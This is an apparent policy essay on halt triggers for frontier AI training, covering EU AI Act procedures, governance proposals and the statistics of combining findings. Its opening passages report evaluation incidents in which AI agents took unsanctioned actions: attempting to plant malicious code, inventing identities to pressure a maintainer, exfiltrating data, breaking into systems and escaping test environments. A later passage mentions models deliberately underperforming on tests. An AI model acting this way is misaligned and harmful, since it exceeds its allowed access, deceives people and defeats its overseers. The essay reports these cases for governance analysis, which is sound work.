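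The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. The investigation has found no resulting harm.

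The institute accepted much of the blame. Some of its prompts were misconfigured, which made the task wrongly appear impossible within the rules. The agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, and no monitor was watching the runs as they happened. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". But in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so faulty prompts do not explain all of the misbehaviour.

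The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and reassessed how it designs tests. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, helped with the work. The institute also planned an independent review by METR.

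Anthropic also stopped external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models for "several weeks" after three incidents of its own involving an outside testing environment, the American radio station WDEZ reported. OpenAI announced that it would review how outsiders test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test, according to CyberScoop. These precautions are sensible, but they also give a developer a say in how rigorously its models can be tested. Under a halt agreement, someone other than the developer should decide what counts as a safe test, perhaps as part of accrediting the institute.

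The pause and the access dispute came almost back to back, so from the end of July until 11 October the UK institute was either unable to run its riskiest cyber tests or waiting for the US government to let it see new American models. If it had been the only body allowed to check a finding of "not crossed", a developer could have trained for more than ten weeks without a full check on its model's cyber abilities. An agreement would need either a second institute ready to take over or a rule on whether training may continue while the first cannot test.

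## How the EU designates models with systemic risk

European Union law already has a two-step trigger. A company must report that its model has reached a certain threshold, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether the model belongs in a class called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The developer of a model in this class has extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents, but does not have to stop training it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model, which the British and American institutes cannot do.

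National authorities have almost no role. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does the daily work and consults or informs a board of member states' representatives before some steps. The procedure therefore has two layers, compared with three in Tern's. The Commission has final authority, although companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

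The EU's figure of 10²⁵ floating-point operations is ten trillion trillion single calculations, such as multiplications. A company with 20,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that number in about two weeks.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Article 51 classes a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. On this wording, a very efficient model could stay below the threshold and still be classed as having systemic risk because of what it can do. Its developer would have to report it too.

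The Commission itself can also designate a model if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII to the Act lists what it must consider. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, an unofficial copy, begins the list with the number of parameters (another word for weights), the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. On a question-and-answer page, the Commission also mentions capability tests, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Counting users makes sense for a product on the market but would be little help with a halt trigger, because a model in training may not have any users.

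A bigger difference from a halt trigger is that the Commission can change the compute threshold to keep picking out the most advanced models, so the threshold can rise as the whole industry improves. A halt trigger has to stay fixed, because help with building a biological weapon is no safer when ten companies' models can provide it.

The EU recently amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no changes to the articles on classification, evaluation or corrective measures.

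### Who has to prove what

The procedure itself is in the European Commission's *Article 52*. It divides the work as follows:

| Step | Who acts | What they must show | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Company | The model meets the condition, or will meet it | Two weeks after it does, or after this becomes known |
| Claim to be an exception | Company | The model's specific characteristics mean that it poses no systemic risk | Together with the notice |
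| Ruling on the claim | Commission | The company's arguments are not good enough | None stated |
| Designation | Commission | Equivalent capabilities or impact, under Annex XIII | None stated |
| Request for reassessment | Company | Objective, detailed and new reasons | No sooner than six months after designation |

Suppose Tern's developer plans to run the 20,000 chips described above for 60 days, for a total of about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Management approves the plan on 1 March, and training is to start on 1 April. The run will pass 10²⁵ operations around 15 April, but the company has known this since 1 March, so its notice is due by 15 March, before training begins. If its own schedule gave the date, the company would struggle to argue that it didn't know until later, even though plans change and runs fail.

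The company also believes that Tern is not dangerous, but it has to make that case in the same notice, before the model exists. It can offer test results from Tern's predecessor, a description of the training data and a forecast of Tern's capabilities. None of this is strong evidence about a more capable model. Article 52 does not provide for adding test results later, though it does not forbid the Commission from reading them.

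If the company's arguments are too weak, the Commission must reject them, and Tern counts as a model with systemic risk. The Commission does not have to prove that Tern is dangerous. The company has to base its case on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary on Technology's Legal Edge. An inconclusive result, like OpenAI's statement in August that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed a threshold, would therefore count against the company. This is roughly the burden of proof that Miotti and Wasil want for a treaty. When the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, however, the Commission has to justify the decision.

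The Commission has no deadline for its ruling, and the presumption stands while the company waits. This is tolerable in the EU because the company can keep training and selling the model if it meets the extra duties. Under a halt agreement, a review without a deadline could keep an innocent company's chips idle for months, or let a dangerous run finish. The agreement would need a deadline for the ruling and a rule for what happens if the international body misses it.

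The right to request reassessment also has a gap, because it covers only companies whose models the Commission designated by its own decision. As the article is worded, a company that reported its model and failed to get an exception has no such right, although it could presumably write again with better evidence. Six months would also be a long wait for a company under a halt that had, for example, removed the dangerous data and retrained its model.

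The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but Article 52 does not require it to publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting a company's arguments. An international body would have to disclose its reasons, because a government that had just lost a ruling would want to check that its rival's companies were treated the same way.

### The scientific panel's alert

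The Commission can also learn about a model from a panel of independent scientists. The panel has 60 members, and its main tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

*Article 90*, on the European Commission's site, lets the panel send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and it can include information the panel has gathered itself. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, after informing the board of member states, but the alert does not oblige it to act.

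Suspicion is a low standard, which is appropriate for people who may never have had access to the model, but the vote is more demanding. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules, requires at least a simple majority of the members, which would be 31 of 60. A few specialists who had spotted something in virology, for example, would first have to persuade many colleagues from other fields. This protects companies from false alarms but takes time. A halt agreement would be safer if a small group of experts could demand a test and the larger majority were required only for the finding itself.

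An alert of this kind would close a gap in Tern's escalation route. If the developer had signed "not crossed" and forwarded nothing, the panel could still have brought the case to the upper layer, provided someone outside the company knew enough to be suspicious.

### From information requests to a recall

When the Commission is interested in a model, it usually starts by asking for documents and information under Article 91. If a company gives false, incomplete or misleading answers, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German trade site.

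The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and can ask for access to the model through the company's programming interface or for access to the source code.

In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that access to a model can include its weights, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that interfere with a proper test. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the testers try. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous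 12 months.

On paper, the AI Office's new powers are far better than the voluntary access that the UK institute gets, but the office is still working out how to use them. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the office asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission its strongest powers. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission requests any measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A halt agreement could include a similar step. A developer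 that offered to stop at the last safe checkpoint might avoid a contested ruling, as long as inspectors could check that it had stopped.

The July regulation also lets the Commission order something close to a provisional halt, though on sales and not on training. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. It could not use this power against a company that had followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model.

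### Does any of this reach a model in training?

The main obstacle is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market (*Article 51*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. If that is right, the AI Office could not insist on testing one of Tern's checkpoints.

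The two-week rule suggests the opposite, since it would be odd to make companies report a run that is going to pass 10²⁵ if the Commission could not act on the model until it was on sale. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model also counts as placed on the market when it is used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Other internal use is exempt, but according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission may therefore have authority over a company whose engineers already use an unreleased model every day.

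That still leaves checkpoints used only for testing. Even if the AI Office could evaluate one, none of the measures in Article 93 is an order to stop training. The Commission could try to argue that pausing a run is a way of reducing a risk, but that argument seems weak, and a company with billions at stake would surely challenge it in court. There would also be a question of whether the Commission's powers apply to runs on computers outside the EU.

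The Commission can warn a company that it may never be able to sell the finished model in the EU. That could well persuade a developer with many European customers, but it would have little effect on a developer that wanted the model for its own research, or on a government that wanted it for its army.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. It also asked companies with systemic-risk models about their extra duties. Cornelißen reports that there were more than 30 recipients, most of them companies that had no existing informal contact with the office.

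In September, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company admitted it publicly. A few days later Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

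In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. The requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story.

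These cases may settle part of the question about training. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. If the Commission may act on what a model does during a company's own tests, it has a stronger case for examining unreleased models. If it may not, the Act covers little of a model's development beyond the two-week notice.

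On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI had confirmed the Hugging Face break-in in July, nearly five months earlier. That delay is not unusual for a regulator building a case that has to hold up in court, but Tern's 60-day run would have finished long before.

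### Is computing power too poor a proxy?

Under the recital that explains the threshold, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. Critics doubt that compute is a strong predictor. Sara Hooker argues, in a paper discussed by Scholefield and colleagues, that the link between compute and ability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. A count of training operations also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers, which can change what it is able to do.

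One argument for using compute as the threshold is that the alternatives are harder to measure or predict. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler point out that there is no standard way to measure the amount and quality of training data together, and that a model's architecture is hard to quantify. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected capabilities in its own proposed threshold but admits that they are hard to predict. Compute requires chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have some chance of detecting and counting them.

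Compute also has an advantage in timing: Tern's developer could report on 15 March, before there was a model to test.

The EU's design deals with some of the errors. The developer of a large but harmless model can claim an exception, and the Commission can designate a small model that is dangerous. This procedure is better at correcting false alarms than misses, because a company with a harmless model knows about the mistake and has every reason to complain, while the developer of a small, dangerous model may prefer to keep quiet. For a halt trigger, misses are the greater worry.

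The EU's compute threshold may also be out of date. President Biden's executive order on AI and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed both used 10²⁶, ten times the EU's figure. Heim and Koessler think regulators should revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. The Commission can change the EU's figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block, but this process is slow. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has assembled experts from around the world to work on how to classify models, and one of their six reports is about compute thresholds (JRC, 2025).

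A halt agreement could reasonably use 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, or a similar figure, as its first filter. Developers would have to report any training run that reached the threshold and open it to testing.

### Dependence on the company's notice

The other common complaint is that the Commission learns about problems too late and from the wrong sources. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

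The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported. Since August, it has been able to learn about such models through a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on others' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. These should work fairly well for a model on the market, because customers and independent researchers can try it. An unreleased model is known mainly to the company's employees, so only the whistleblower tool is likely to be much use, and it depends on an employee noticing a problem and being willing to risk their career to report it.

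An agreement could reduce this dependence by requiring the data centre's owner to report training runs too. Tern's developer rents its computers, and the owner could hardly miss 20,000 chips working on one job for two months. The owner would not know what Tern could do, but if it reported a run that the developer had not, the bodies in the upper layers would know which run to investigate.

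## Where final authority can sit

The European Commission has final authority over its designations, subject to court review, because the EU's member states gave that power to a common executive. The United States and China have no common executive. An agreement between them could leave final authority with the home state, share it among national institutes, or create an international body to hold it. It could also let any layer stop a run immediately, with the international body then confirming or lifting the halt.

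All four arrangements should produce the same result when a model is plainly dangerous or plainly harmless, but they are likely to differ on borderline models.

### A borderline version of Tern

Suppose the trial with inexperienced volunteers has a less dramatic result this time. People with Tern's help plan six of the ten laboratory steps correctly, and people without it plan four. The agreement makes "serious help" with biological weapons a trigger but sets no numerical threshold. Ten days after saving the checkpoint, the company signs "not crossed, with some uncertainty". The home state's institute runs its own tests and on day 30 also concludes "not crossed". An institute in a rival state reads the same results and decides that two extra steps out of ten are serious help. Training is due to end on day 90.

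Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, wants governments to have the power to block training. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he thinks contested judgement calls about blocking a model are unavoidable given the state of the science, but the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

### The home state decides and others verify

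If the home state has final authority, its institute's finding settles the matter on day 30 and Tern's training continues to completion. Other states may verify that the institute tested the registered checkpoint and followed the agreed procedure, but they can't replace its judgement with their own.

Giving the national safety institute the final decision is quick, leaves the decision with the public body that can get closest to the model, and keeps the model's details within the country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) recommends that domestic regulators deal with companies, partly for these reasons. An international inspector with enough access to judge a frontier model would probably learn secrets that could then spread, and a local regulator can respond faster to a violation.

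One proposal is for an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or AI projects. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. Participating countries would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. Within each country, a developer would need a licence for any model above a compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks.

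The organisation would therefore not rule on Tern. Trager and colleagues do not name a capability at which a regulator must withdraw a licence, or describe how another state could appeal against a regulator's finding. The organisation could withdraw the home state's certification, but that would punish a whole national industry over two steps in a volunteer trial. Withdrawal is a more plausible response to a long run of lenient findings. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly, but the country would still impose any penalty.

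AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also leaves regulation to each country but lets rivals inspect far more. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without fearing that the other will race ahead. Under the plan, companies must reveal their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. As a last resort, each side can destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own too.

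A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes the passage that comes closest to stating who has final authority. In that passage, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The general rule is that a practice ends everywhere once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

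For Tern, this means the home institute's finding stands unless the rival government cares enough to object and is strong enough to prevail. The plan has no procedure between the presidents' phone call and the destruction of data centres. The reviewer thinks governments would hesitate to sign such a deal, since international agreements are supposed to limit bargaining by force. He also suspects the gap exists because a procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would gladly adopt a better design, and considered even the loose version a significant improvement on the present.

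Rivals have reason to distrust a home state's finding because the home state may want its own company to win. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared its inspections to those of a lift company. A sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift would be less credible.

Supporters can reply that governments already control what happens on their territory, so verification only adds to what rivals know. A sceptical state could also assess other countries' regulators itself, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for air safety. These checks would ease the fear of fraud but do little about the fear of leniency. Inspectors could confirm every detail of Tern's tests and still have no say on whether two extra steps are serious. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*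 similarly argues that monitoring does not remove the need for trust, because states must still trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes.

### A network of institutes decides together

Scholefield and colleagues would give an international network of safety institutes "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". The institutes would set the compute threshold, approve how often models are tested during development, and test each model with access to its inner workings. Their proposed treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and would need the United States and China as members.

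Their detailed recommendations don't settle whether Tern should be paused. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states have to pause it only if the institutes "determine" that it does. The rival's institute is not convinced that Tern is safe, and the network has not determined that it is dangerous. Tern would therefore stop under a strict reading of the first phrase but continue under a strict reading of the second.

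The recommendations also contain no voting rule or procedure for handling disagreement among institutes. If every institute has to be convinced, the rival's doubt is enough to stop Tern, while under majority voting the other members decide. The voting rule also affects how often the network misses a crossing or raises a false alarm. Whatever the vote, the states bear "ultimate responsibility" for enforcing a pause, and the recommendations include no next step if the home state refuses.

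A network has advantages over a single home institute. No one government controls the decision, and the members already employ people who test models, so nobody would have to build a large new organisation. If the members had agreed beforehand which tests counted, they could probably vote within days of seeing the results.

Access to evidence would be uneven across the network. Scholefield and colleagues cite Ziosi and others, who explain that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction. Most members would then have to rely on the home institute's results when they vote. Sharing the model with every member would fix that, but each institute that holds a copy is another place a spy could steal it from.

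China has no official national institute to cast its vote, although researchers have identified five Chinese institutions that together perform similar functions. Beijing would have to choose one of them to represent it or create a new one.

The members also work for governments, so their votes on an American or Chinese model might follow alliances. Even a close ally's institute lost access to new American models this autumn because the White House asked companies to withhold them. Testers may also have little influence at home. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where the people who know most about testing models often lack regulatory or political authority. A treaty that let them stop a foreign company's training run would give them more power abroad than they have at home.

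The best reply is that specialists who run the same tests and sign their reasons would find a purely political vote hard to defend to their colleagues. Scholefield and colleagues add that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. Both measures would help the members agree on what Tern did in the tests, but would do less to settle what "serious help" means.

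### An international body decides

Under this arrangement, the home institute sends Tern's file and the rival's objection to the international body on day 30, and a panel there takes a month to rule. If nothing else stops the run, Tern will have trained for 60 days since the checkpoint by the time the ruling arrives, and a finding of "crossed" will prevent only the last 30 days of training.

A panel takes longer to decide, but its members do not answer to the developer's government. Rivals would find its decisions easier to accept than each other's findings, provided they had agreed on how to choose the panel.

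An international body's workload might be manageable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international governance could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three firms, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of sensitive equipment that nuclear suppliers control. These figures suggest that an international body could find and count the chips, but they aren't evidence about whether it could judge a volunteer trial.

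Trager and colleagues take the IAEA as one of their models. The agency inspects nuclear sites and refers violations to the UN Security Council. They expect this to be harder with AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency verifies declarations only from states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI body would have to examine the leading powers themselves. The Council's permanent members share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else, but their interests diverge on AI. Since each can veto the Council's decisions, a referral about an American or Chinese model could easily be blocked.

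The body's own voting rules could also leave final authority with the home state in practice. Trager and colleagues list several ways to keep powerful states in such an organisation, including weighted votes, permanent board seats and decisions by consensus. If a trigger finding needed consensus, the home state could block it. An expert panel that no government could overrule would avoid this, but would make powerful states less willing to join.

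A more basic difficulty is that the panel must either rule on incomplete evidence or learn things that the developer and its government want to keep secret. The IAEA has some experience with secret evidence. It began to consider intelligence from member states after the Gulf War revealed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq. Governments could brief the director general and a few staff in private, and the agency could still check what it heard for itself. Trager and colleagues expect similar procedures to help with AI without fully solving the problem. For example, a company that had discovered how to train models with a tenth of the computing power would not want even a few foreign staff to know the method.

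Tern's panel may not need to know that much. It has to judge what the model can do, and that judgment depends more on test results, prompts and tools than on the training method. It would need deeper access if someone suspected that the testers had not brought out the model's full abilities, or that the model was deliberately underperforming.

Some proposals would solve the access problem by having an international institution build the models. According to Scholefield and colleagues, for instance, Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium. Such an institution would have all the evidence, but also a developer's reasons to keep a training run going. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international research institute from their treaty.

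### Any layer can stop the run, and the top layer confirms

In the last arrangement, one body can start a halt and another decides whether it becomes final. On day 30 the rival's institute gives notice that it considers the threshold crossed, and training stops. The panel rules on day 60. If it finds "not crossed", the company resumes training, having lost a month. If it finds "crossed", the halt becomes final, and Tern is no more capable than it was on day 30.

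This arrangement combines the speed of the lower layers with the acceptability of the international body. None of the three proposals works this way, but it could fill a gap in each. In Plan A, it would give a worried government an option between protesting by telephone and destroying data centres.

If only the company and the home institute can give notice, Tern keeps training, since both concluded "not crossed" and the panel has no halt to confirm. The arrangement would then protect against a slow international body but not against a lenient home state. To protect against that leniency, the agreement has to let foreign institutes start a halt, and they can use that power well only if they can see the evidence.

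It would also let rival governments interrupt each other's companies. A month's halt is expensive for a developer renting 20,000 chips, even if the panel eventually finds in its favour. *Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a similar fear about Plan A, that a state might cripple everyone's computing power because it expected to suffer less than its rival. The reviewer adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear signal because radar can detect missiles, while the evidence that an AI model is dangerous comes from experts who often disagree.

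An agreement could discourage abuse by requiring test results that the panel can reproduce, and by making a state pay for the idle chips if its notice fails. But an institute that is 60% confident that a borderline model has reached the trigger might stay silent if being wrong would cost its government tens of millions of dollars. A cap on the number of failed notices per year would deter frivolous notices while discouraging fewer sincere ones.

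This looks like the best of the four arrangements for a model such as Tern, if the panel is fast and access to evidence is broad. A mistaken notice delays the run by a month, whereas a mistaken "not crossed" from a home state with final authority lets the run finish. This arrangement is also the most demanding politically, because governments have to accept an interruption by a rival and then an international ruling.

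### Is an international layer needed now?

Neither the United States nor China has offered to accept anything like this, and some of the most influential people in American AI think domestic measures should come first. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". The steps need not come strictly in that order. Amodei's November sequel deals mainly with American legislation, including a government power to block dangerous training, and repeats that the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

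Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research. Lifland replies that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

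The disagreement is largely about how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. If that is roughly right, a domestic slowdown could use up the lead before even Amodei's year had passed, unless export controls widened the gap. Lifland's group also estimates that Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. These forecasts are uncertain and come from people who favour a deal, but they weaken the case for postponing the international layer.

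David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, wants AI companies to slow down without waiting for a treaty or a statute. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wanted them to do so without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred product liability to a system of official approval. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him as saying that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". The White House accord two weeks later was also voluntary. Around the same time, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

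Companies can adopt a voluntary approach immediately, but critics doubt that it will bind anyone. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind, and that the same is true of countries. Liability cannot replace a trigger finding either, because a court usually awards damages after the harm and could not decide on day 30 whether Tern should stop.

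Others want the US and China to cooperate without a common decision-maker. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two countries pursue AI safety in parallel and learn from each other's technical rules. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* questions whether they should treat their dialogue like an arms control negotiation. Both approaches would leave each government with the final say over its own companies. Wagman (2026) goes further in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust, as long as each side was confident enough that the other was also constrained.

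Asia Society argues that neither the United States nor China yet has the kind of institution such a pact would need, one that combines the ability to test models with national security authority and access to top leaders. Without agencies that can define thresholds and authorise action, an agreement between presidents produces "a channel rather than a process". China would also have to accept the terms, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects it to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A halt trigger could have that effect if it froze training while an American model was ahead, even if a neutral body made the finding.

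## How the rule for combining findings changes misses and false alarms

In the borderline version of Tern, the developer and the home state's institute found "not crossed", but a rival state's institute found "crossed". Whether training stops depends on the rule for combining their findings. The basic mathematics of such rules comes from a theory of how organisations choose investments.

### Screening in series and in parallel

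In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of screening projects when every screener makes mistakes. In a hierarchy, the screeners work in series. A lower bureau forwards only the projects it accepts, and a higher bureau chooses among those. In a polyarchy, two firms screen in parallel, and a project goes ahead if either accepts it.

Suppose each screener accepts a particular project with probability p, and their errors are independent. The hierarchy accepts the project with probability p², and the polyarchy with probability p + (1 − p)p, because the second firm considers the project whenever the first refuses it. The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is positive unless the screeners are certain to accept or certain to refuse. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

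The difference also equals the probability that the two screeners disagree. Both structures give the same result when the screeners agree, so choosing between them means choosing what to do with split verdicts. Sah and Stiglitz show that if good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, the polyarchy does better when a screener is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

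For a halt trigger, the "project" is the halt. The layers work in parallel if any one of them can stop a run, and in series if all of them must agree to stop it. An agreement's wording can make it hard to tell which rule applies. For example, "Training may continue only if all three layers find the model below the threshold" lets any single layer stop the run, even though it sounds like a demand for unanimity.

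### Three rules for three layers

The developer is layer 1, the national institute layer 2 and the international body layer 3. A layer's detection rate, d, is the probability that it finds "crossed" when the model has crossed the threshold, so its miss rate is 1 − d. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it finds "crossed" when the model has not crossed the threshold.

Assume for now that the layers' errors are independent: for a model that has crossed, a miss by one layer makes a miss by another no more likely, and the same goes for false alarms. The combined detection rates are then:

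- **Any layer suffices:** 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃). The system misses a crossing only if all three layers miss it.
- **Two of three:** d₁d₂ + d₁d₃ + d₂d₃ − 2d₁d₂d₃. Each of the first three terms includes the case where all three layers detect the crossing, so the last term removes the two extra counts.
- **All must agree:** d₁d₂d₃.

Replacing each d with f gives the combined false-alarm rates. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives a formula for committees of any size that require any number of approvals, assuming that all members are equally good judges.

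In this invented example, 50 of the 1,000 models tested have crossed and 950 have not. The developer detects 60% of crossings and raises false alarms on 2% of the models that have not crossed. The institute and the international body each detect 80% and raise false alarms on 5%, though the body can only do this well if someone repeats the tests for it.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Crossings caught, of 50 | False halts, of 950 | Share of halts that are right |
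|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer | 0.984 | 0.116 | 49 | 110 | 31% |
| Two of three | 0.832 | 0.0044 | 42 | 4 | 91% |
| All three | 0.384 | 0.00005 | 19 | Almost none | Over 99% |

The 31% is 0.05 × 0.984 divided by the total probability of a halt, 0.05 × 0.984 + 0.95 × 0.116. More than two-thirds of the halts under this rule would be mistakes, although every layer is right about at least 95% of the models that have not crossed. This happens because those models outnumber the ones that have crossed by 19 to 1. If half of the models tested had crossed, 89% of the halts would be right. A rule that lets any layer stop a run is therefore more acceptable when a good first filter sends fewer harmless models to the layers.

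The same numbers allow a rough estimate for Tern, the borderline case. If the company, the home institute and the rival's institute had the error rates in the example, and only the rival's institute found "crossed", the chance that Tern had crossed would be about 7%. If two of the three found "crossed", the chance would be about 84%.

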